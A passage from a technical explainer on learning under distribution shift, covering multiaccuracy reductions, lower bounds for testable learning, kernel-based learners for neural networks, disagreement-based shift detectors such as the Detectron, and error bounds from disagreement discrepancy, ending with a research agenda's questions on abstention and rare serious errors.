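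The copied first answer is independent of the third, so processing it cannot help predict the third. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) had already proved that processing the output of a single multiaccurate predictor does not, in general, give even a weak agnostic learner.

Casacuberta and colleagues get around this by calling the multiaccurate learner many times. Each new predictor must be multiaccurate within groups of patients for whom a running average of the earlier predictors is similar. Among patients who gave the same first two answers, the number of yes answers determines the third. A predictor that is multiaccurate within each of these groups must predict the third answer correctly.

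To enforce multiaccuracy within a group, the algorithm keeps that group's true labels and draws all other patients' labels from the previous predictor. It changes only the labels, so the learner's inputs always come from the training marginal. Eventually, a weighted average of the processed predictors does nearly as well as the best concept.

To achieve an excess error of ε, the reduction makes up to about 1/ε⁵ calls to a learner with a multiaccuracy error of order ε². Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 requires up to about 100,000 calls to a learner with a multiaccuracy error of about 0.01. The number of calls is large but polynomial in 1/ε, which is enough to transfer hardness results.

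### Lower bounds for halfspaces

Agnostic learning of Gaussian halfspaces to excess error α takes about d^(1/α²) steps in the statistical query model. A TDS learner with shift multiaccuracy error ε gives an agnostic learner with excess error of order √ε. Setting α = √ε shows that the TDS learner needs d^Ω(1/ε) steps, where Ω hides a constant in the exponent. The best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²) steps.

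The only earlier lower bound, about d^(log 1/ε), came from the noiseless setting. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the new lower bound raises the exponent of d from about 5 to 100, while the exponent in the upper bound is 10,000. The remaining gap comes from the square root lost in the reduction.

Stavropoulos derives similar bounds for other classes. The table gives the exponent of d for Gaussian inputs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

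| Concept class | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | k⁶/ε² | log k + 1/ε |
| Degree-q threshold functions of intrinsic dimension k | q⁶k⁵/ε⁴ | q²/ε |

These lower bounds apply to learners that meet the stricter requirement. A learner that guarantees only λ + opt + ε might still be faster.

### How many records a learner needs

The stricter requirement also makes it possible to estimate how many records agnostic TDS learning needs for any class, leaving aside computing time. The estimate uses Rademacher complexity. Draw m inputs x₁, …, x_m from A and give each a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity R_m is the average, over the inputs and signs, of

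maximum over f in the class of |σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_m f(x_m)| / m.

The Rademacher complexity of a class is 1 if the class can fit every labelling of the m inputs, and close to 0 if no concept fits random labels much better than guessing. For halfspaces in d dimensions it is of order √(d/m), so it falls to about ε once m reaches d/ε².

Stavropoulos proves that if R_m is at most ε, about m records are enough for an excess error of order ε, up to factors polynomial in 1/ε. If R_m is still larger than some constant times ε, and the class contains the constant rules and the opposite of each concept, the learner needs at least about √m records.

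These numbers can be very large for the class of monotone rules and their opposites. Suppose each record holds 1,000 uniform yes-or-no answers. Even among 10^50 random patients, there is almost certainly no pair in which one patient answers yes to every question the other does. Any labelling of these patients then matches some monotone rule, so R_m is practically 1. For small enough ε, a TDS learner therefore needs on the order of 10^25 records.

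The proof uses a simpler problem, identity testing against a class of distinguishers, which *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* introduced in July 2026. The tester is given A's marginal and unlabelled records from B. It must accept if the marginals are equal, and reject if some concept labels noticeably more patients +1 in one hospital than in the other. Such a tester could check whether any subgroup that a small decision tree can describe is overrepresented among people with a disease.

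The upper bound for identity testing works because B can estimate the Rademacher complexity from its own records. B assigns random labels to these records and looks for the concept that best fits the labels. If the fit is much better than it would be at A, the tester rejects. Otherwise, the sample is large enough to estimate the share of records that every concept labels +1, and the tester compares these shares with those at A.

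The proof of the lower bound splits m of A's records at random into two halves. If R_m is large, some concept labels one half mostly +1 and the other mostly −1. A hospital whose patients come only from one half is then far from A as measured by that concept. But its records look like fresh records from A until one repeats, which is unlikely before about √m draws.

### From identity testing to TDS learning

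An identity tester alone does not ensure a small discrepancy, because it compares only the sets that single concepts label +1. In the earlier example with four clusters in the plane, every halfspace through the origin labels half of each hospital's patients +1. The tester can therefore accept even though the learned rule x₁ − x₂ > 0 misclassifies all of B's patients.

Stavropoulos adapts a method from *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that runs the same tester a second time on a mixed sample. For a fixed classifier h, the mixture works as follows:

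1. Draw one of B's records. If h predicts +1, keep the record with probability 1/2.
2. If the record is not kept, draw records from A until one passes a filter, and use that one instead. The filter passes records that h labels −1 always, and those it labels +1 with probability 1/2.

If the marginals are equal, the mixed sample has the same distribution as A, so the tester should accept it. In the cluster example, a quarter of the mixed sample comes from B's lower cluster, a quarter from A's right cluster and half from A's left cluster. The true rule, x₁ + x₂ > 0, labels only the right cluster +1. The tester rejects because only 1/4 of the mixed sample is labeled +1, compared with 1/2 in A.

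If both tests pass and h predicts +1 about equally often in both hospitals, the localised discrepancy is small. An agnostic learner can supply a multiaccurate h, and combining that learner with these checks gives a TDS learner.

The reverse reduction labels every patient in hospital A +1 and gives these records to a TDS learner. If the learner accepts, its classifier must predict +1 for nearly all of hospital B's patients. The classifier's small shift multiaccuracy error then ensures that every concept labels about the same share of patients +1 in both hospitals. The labels follow a single concept, so the lower bound of √m holds even in the realisable setting.

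The quadratic gap between m and √m is small compared with the numbers for monotone rules, but it matters for simpler classes. For halfspaces with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 10,000 and 100 records, ignoring constants and the extra factors of 1/ε.

For identity testing, no formula based on Rademacher complexity alone can close the gap between the bounds, because each bound is nearly exact for some classes. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* gives the example of unions of k intervals on a line, for which about √k records are enough at a fixed ε. A TDS learner would still need about k labelled records from Hospital A, because learning such a union takes that many.

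## Neural networks: proved guarantees and practical tests

Many classifiers in use today are neural networks, which the algorithms described so far don't cover. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS learners for neural networks, but they work only for small networks and well-behaved training data. For the large networks used in practice, researchers have built tests based on ideas from the theory, but these tests lack its guarantees.

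### Predicting numbers instead of labels

A neural network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed function, called an activation, to each resulting number, and repeats these steps. Common activations are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the ReLU, max(0, z). The networks in the 2025 paper output a number, such as the cost of a patient's treatment. The loss of a predictor h is the square root of the average of (y − h(x))². If a TDS learner accepts, its test loss must be at most λ + opt + ε, where λ and opt are losses instead of error rates.

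An error in predicting a number can be arbitrarily large, unlike an error in predicting a label, which counts as one mistake. Suppose the outcome is 0 for every patient at A and for all but one in a billion patients at B, and is about 31,600 for those rare patients. If a measurement x is also about 31,600 for the rare patients and below 10 for everyone else, a single ReLU, max(0, x − 10), fits everyone. A learner that predicts 0 for everyone has a squared test loss of about 1, yet a sample of a million records from B would almost never include one of the rare patients.

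The learner therefore needs an assumption about B's labels. Limiting the average of y² would not rule out this example, because that average is only 1, but limiting the average of y⁴ would, because it is about a billion. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit on a moment of degree above 2 is necessary. They still assume nothing about B's marginal.

In another respect, these networks are easier than halfspaces. A halfspace's label jumps at the boundary, so earlier TDS learners had to assume that few of A's patients are close to any boundary. The learner here does not need that assumption because the networks are Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a proportional amount.

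### Replacing monomials with a kernel

On a bounded region, a low-degree polynomial can closely approximate such a network. But a polynomial of degree 10 in 100 measurements has about 4.7 × 10^13 monomials, far too many to list. A kernel avoids listing them. For two measurements,

(1 + x·z)² = 1 + 2x₁z₁ + 2x₂z₂ + x₁²z₁² + x₂²z₂² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂.

The kernel (1 + x·z)^10 equals the inner product of two lists of suitably scaled monomials, one for x and one for z. With 100 measurements, computing it takes only a little over 100 multiplications. The 2025 paper uses a more elaborate kernel of the same kind.

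A classical result, the representer theorem, shows that the best fit to m records z₁, …, z_m has the form a₁K(z₁, x) + … + a_m K(z_m, x), where K is the kernel. The learner then has to find m weights instead of 10^13 coefficients. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw m labelled records from A and m unlabelled ones from B. Reject if any of B's records lies outside the ball that contains A's distribution.
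2. Fit a weighted sum p of kernels to A's labels by least squares, with a limit on its size.
3. Treat the kernel values K(z, x) for all 2m records z as 2m new measurements of a patient x. Compute them for fresh records from both hospitals, again rejecting if any of B's is outside the ball.
4. Find the combination of these measurements whose average square is the largest multiple of its value at A. Reject if this ratio is noticeably above 1.
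5. Otherwise accept, and output p, cut off at the largest possible label.

To see why the output does well at B, let f be the network that achieves λ. By the representer theorem, some combination q of the 2m measurements is close to f on the records from both hospitals, which is why step 3 includes B's records. The learner doesn't know q, but p − q is also a combination of these measurements, so step 4 ensures that p and q are almost as close at B as at A. At A, both fit the labels, so the distance between them is at most about opt plus the training loss of f. Adding the test loss of f bounds the output's loss at B by about λ + opt.

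Step 4 resembles spectral outlier removal, but the allowed ratio is only slightly above 1. The learner must accept when there is no shift, so two samples from A have to give similar averages. They might not if some combination were close to 0 for nearly everyone at A and very large for a few. The theorem rules this out by assuming A's distribution is hypercontractive, which is true of uniform bits and log-concave distributions.

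The running time is polynomial, but the algorithm needs many records. With ε = 0.1 and every other parameter and logarithm in the formulas set to 1, step 1 needs about 10,000 records from each hospital and step 3 needs about 10^15.

### Which networks the theorem covers

The table gives running times for a fixed limit on the labels. k is the number of neurons (units that apply an activation) in the first hidden layer, and t is the number of weight matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has t = 2. The weights must be bounded.

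| Network | Bounded training inputs | Unbounded, with tails like a Gaussian's |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sigmoid | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | d^poly(k log 1/ε) |
| Single ReLU | poly(d) · 2^O(1/ε) | d^poly(1/ε) |
| Sigmoid, t matrices | poly(d) · 2^O((log 1/ε)^(t−1)) | d^poly(k (log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| Any Lipschitz activations, t matrices | poly(d) · 2^Õ(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε) | d^poly(k · 2^(t−1)/ε) |

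For bounded inputs, these running times match the best known for learning without shift. But with general activations, the running time for a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons is 2^632, or about 10^190, at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For unbounded inputs, the kernel saves no time, so the learner matches moments instead. The proof uses uniform approximation, where a single polynomial is within ε of the network everywhere in a ball, instead of a sandwiching pair. Outside the ball, the polynomial can be far from the network, but the moment test limits how many of B's patients are there. The proof requires A's tails to fall off faster than exponentially because the polynomial grows quickly outside the ball.

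In both cases, the learner outputs a polynomial or a sum of kernels rather than training a neural network. The theorem compares the learner's error with that of the best small network, and it gives no guarantee for a network that a hospital already has.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Suppose Hospital B has a trained network h and wants to know whether it still works. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, introduces a test for this called the Detectron. Like Rejectron, it looks for classifiers that agree with h at A and disagree with it at B, but it trains them with ordinary methods, such as gradient descent, instead of calling a perfect minimiser.

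1. Train a new classifier to fit A's labels and disagree with h on B's m records. Stop early if its accuracy on held-out records from A falls by more than 5%.
2. Set aside the records from B on which it disagrees with h, and train another classifier on the rest. Train at most five.
3. Compute the share of B's records on which at least one classifier disagreed.
4. Do the same for 100 random samples of m unused records from A. Raise an alarm if B's share is higher than about 95% of theirs.

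Step 4 is necessary because flexible classifiers can learn to disagree even on familiar patients. If they train for too long, they disagree on nearly every patient in both hospitals.

With two labels, disagreeing means predicting the opposite label. With more than two, the Detectron trains the classifier towards equal probabilities for every label except the one h predicts. Each disagreement has weight 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of records from B. With 50 records, all the disagreements together have a total weight of 50/51, which is less than the weight of one agreement on a record from A. Rejectron also prioritizes agreement on A's records, but it does so by copying them many times, which is impractical for large data sets.

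The researchers tested the Detectron on three shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of a standard set of small photographs. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the UCI heart disease data contains patient records from several countries. The table shows how often a variant of the Detectron that uses the classifiers' uncertainty detected each shift at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The figure in brackets is the best result among seven other methods.

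| Data | 10 test records | 20 test records | 50 test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Camelyon17 | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart disease | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

These are good results for so few records, and *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) still preferred the Detectron for samples of fewer than 100. But all three shifts reduce accuracy, so the table doesn't show how often the test flags a harmless shift.

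Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, address this problem with a method called D3M. It trains a network whose last layer is random, draws many versions of that layer, and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the average prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high at B. They prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, under assumptions about the shift. B doesn't need A's training data or any retraining, which matters when patient records are confidential. However, the search for disagreement is weaker because the random versions mostly agree with one another, and the researchers had to add extra randomness to the predictions.

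*Suitability Filter* (2025) tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. On one set of satellite images, it detected every drop of more than 3%. Its guaranteed limit on false approvals holds only if the data meet certain conditions.

### Turning disagreement into an error bound

The Detectron raises an alarm but doesn't estimate the test error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from an identity. If one rule f labels everyone correctly in both hospitals, then

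test error of h = training error of h + [Pr_B(h ≠ f) − Pr_A(h ≠ f)].

The localised discrepancy is the maximum of the bracket over many possible rules f. Rosenfeld and Garg instead replace f with a single classifier, the critic, which they train to make the bracket as large as possible. The critic is linear, and its inputs are either h's internal features or h's logits, the final scores that h gives to the labels.

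Gradient descent can't maximise the bracket directly, because a small change in the critic's weights usually changes no labels, so it minimises a smooth surrogate loss instead. On A's records, this is the ordinary log loss for predicting h's label. On B's records, it is log₂(1 + e^u), where u is the critic's score for h's label minus its average score for the other labels. The loss on B's records is at least 1 when the critic agrees with h and approaches 0 as u falls.

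With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting bound is

test error ≤ training error + critic's discrepancy + √((n_A + 4n_B) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_A n_B)),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of records, and the first two terms are measured on those records. With 10,000 from each hospital and δ = 1%, the last term is 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 from B, the size of the smallest test sets in the experiments, it is about 19 points.

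The bound requires the unproved assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because they train the critic to make h fail, whereas the true rule isn't chosen for that purpose. But, as they also point out, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error, so the case for the bound is mainly empirical.

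The bound was tested on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table shows how often the true error was within the bound.

| Method | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 41.7% |
| Best of four earlier methods | 30.0% | 18.3% |

The safest version also gave the loosest estimates of accuracy. With ordinary training, they were off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the version that used logits.

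Domain-adversarial training trains a network to produce features that make the two hospitals look alike. Any critic with discrepancy D can be turned into a classifier that identifies a record's hospital with accuracy (1 + D)/2. If the features allow at most 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10%, however many mistakes h makes at B. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure before measuring it.

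### Corrections in 2025

If a kind of patient is common in both hospitals, training pushes the critic to agree with h about such patients at A and to disagree at B. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reduces this conflict by giving less weight to patients at B who resemble those at A. This assumes that h does no worse on such patients at B than at A. With logits and ordinary training, the average gap between the bound and the true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 percentage points. But the bound held in 93.4% of cases, down from 98.9%, although δ was 1%.

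Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two labels, minimising either earlier surrogate can fail to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

Suppose there are five labels, and one kind of patient makes up 2% of A's patients and 4% of B's. Disagreeing with h about these patients adds 2 percentage points to a critic's discrepancy, so the best critic disagrees. But with equal weight on both hospitals, the Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives h's label a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four labels 1/6. The critic's most likely label is then still h's, so it agrees with h. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss has the same fault in a narrower range of cases.

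Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic gives to h's label. In the example, the best q is again 1/3, but the loss doesn't determine how the other 2/3 is divided among the other four labels. If one label gets all of it, the critic disagrees with h, as it should. If the four labels share it equally, the critic still agrees with h. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't guarantee the right answer, which contradicts the paper's theorem that it always maximises the discrepancy. The proof assumes that the most likely label has a probability above 1/2, which needn't be true with more than two labels.

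The new loss still did better in experiments, finding the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. On the heart disease data with five labels and ten test records, the chance that the Detectron ranks a shifted sample as more suspicious than an unshifted one rose from 82% to 91%. Even with the new loss, the error bounds failed more often than δ allows when δ was small.

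### When the search finds no disagreement

A better loss improves the search for the largest discrepancy, but training still gives only a lower limit on it, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. The earlier estimates of the distance between hospitals had the same problem.

Suppose h has a training error of 2% and the best critic found has a discrepancy of 5%, so the reported bound is 7%, ignoring sampling error. If the search missed the true rule, and that rule has a discrepancy of 40%, the test error is 42%. Restarting the search from many random points makes such a miss less likely but can't rule it out. For halfspaces, even telling a large discrepancy from a small one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient search can always succeed unless P = NP. The true rule may also be outside the class of critics, in which case even a perfect search could miss it.

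The Chow test avoids this problem because it covers every concept in the class at once instead of searching for one. But it only works for classes and training marginals with low-degree sandwiching polynomials.

If the search finds a critic that agrees with h at A but disagrees with it on many fresh records from B, this proves that A's data doesn't determine the labels at B, though h may still be right and the critic wrong.

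The Detectron's 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to completeness in TDS learning because it limits alarms when there is no shift. It doesn't limit missed shifts, so it doesn't provide soundness. With ten images from CIFAR-10.1, the test missed the shift 65% of the time.

### Large deployed models

These methods suit tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as marking comments as toxic. Mishra and Liu include such an experiment, using features from a language model. An alarm from this kind of test is a good reason to collect labels, but the absence of an alarm is not a good reason to skip collecting them. For models that write free text, it is harder to tell whether two answers disagree, and Mishra and Liu leave that extension to future work. The proved guarantees are even further from covering these models, since they apply to small networks and training distributions with known properties.

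*Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for principled ways to let AI agents abstain on unsafe or low-confidence items while their overseers still learn as much as possible. PQ learning solves part of this problem because it limits both errors and abstentions on familiar inputs. But it needs a batch of test inputs in advance, and it doesn't determine what the overseer should learn from the rejected ones.

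The agenda also covers how to keep a system's error rate at ε once it is in use. Training a model continually on new data reduces the shift, but AISI notes that this controls only average performance, so single errors can still occur. In some settings, one error could cause large-scale harm.

If a system makes a million decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error is 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% requires an error rate of about 10^(−8). Rejectron's error limit shrinks in proportion to √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension of the class and n is the number of records. Even with v = 1, guaranteeing that rate would take on the order of 10^16 records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

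An average error also doesn't show how serious individual errors are. If a network predicts drug doses with a root-mean-square error of 1 mg, one patient in 10,000 could still get a dose that is wrong by 100 mg. AISI therefore asks whether theory can bound the largest harm from a mistake, and whether developers can restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases. For example, a pump with a fixed maximum limits the drug dose whatever distribution the patients come from.
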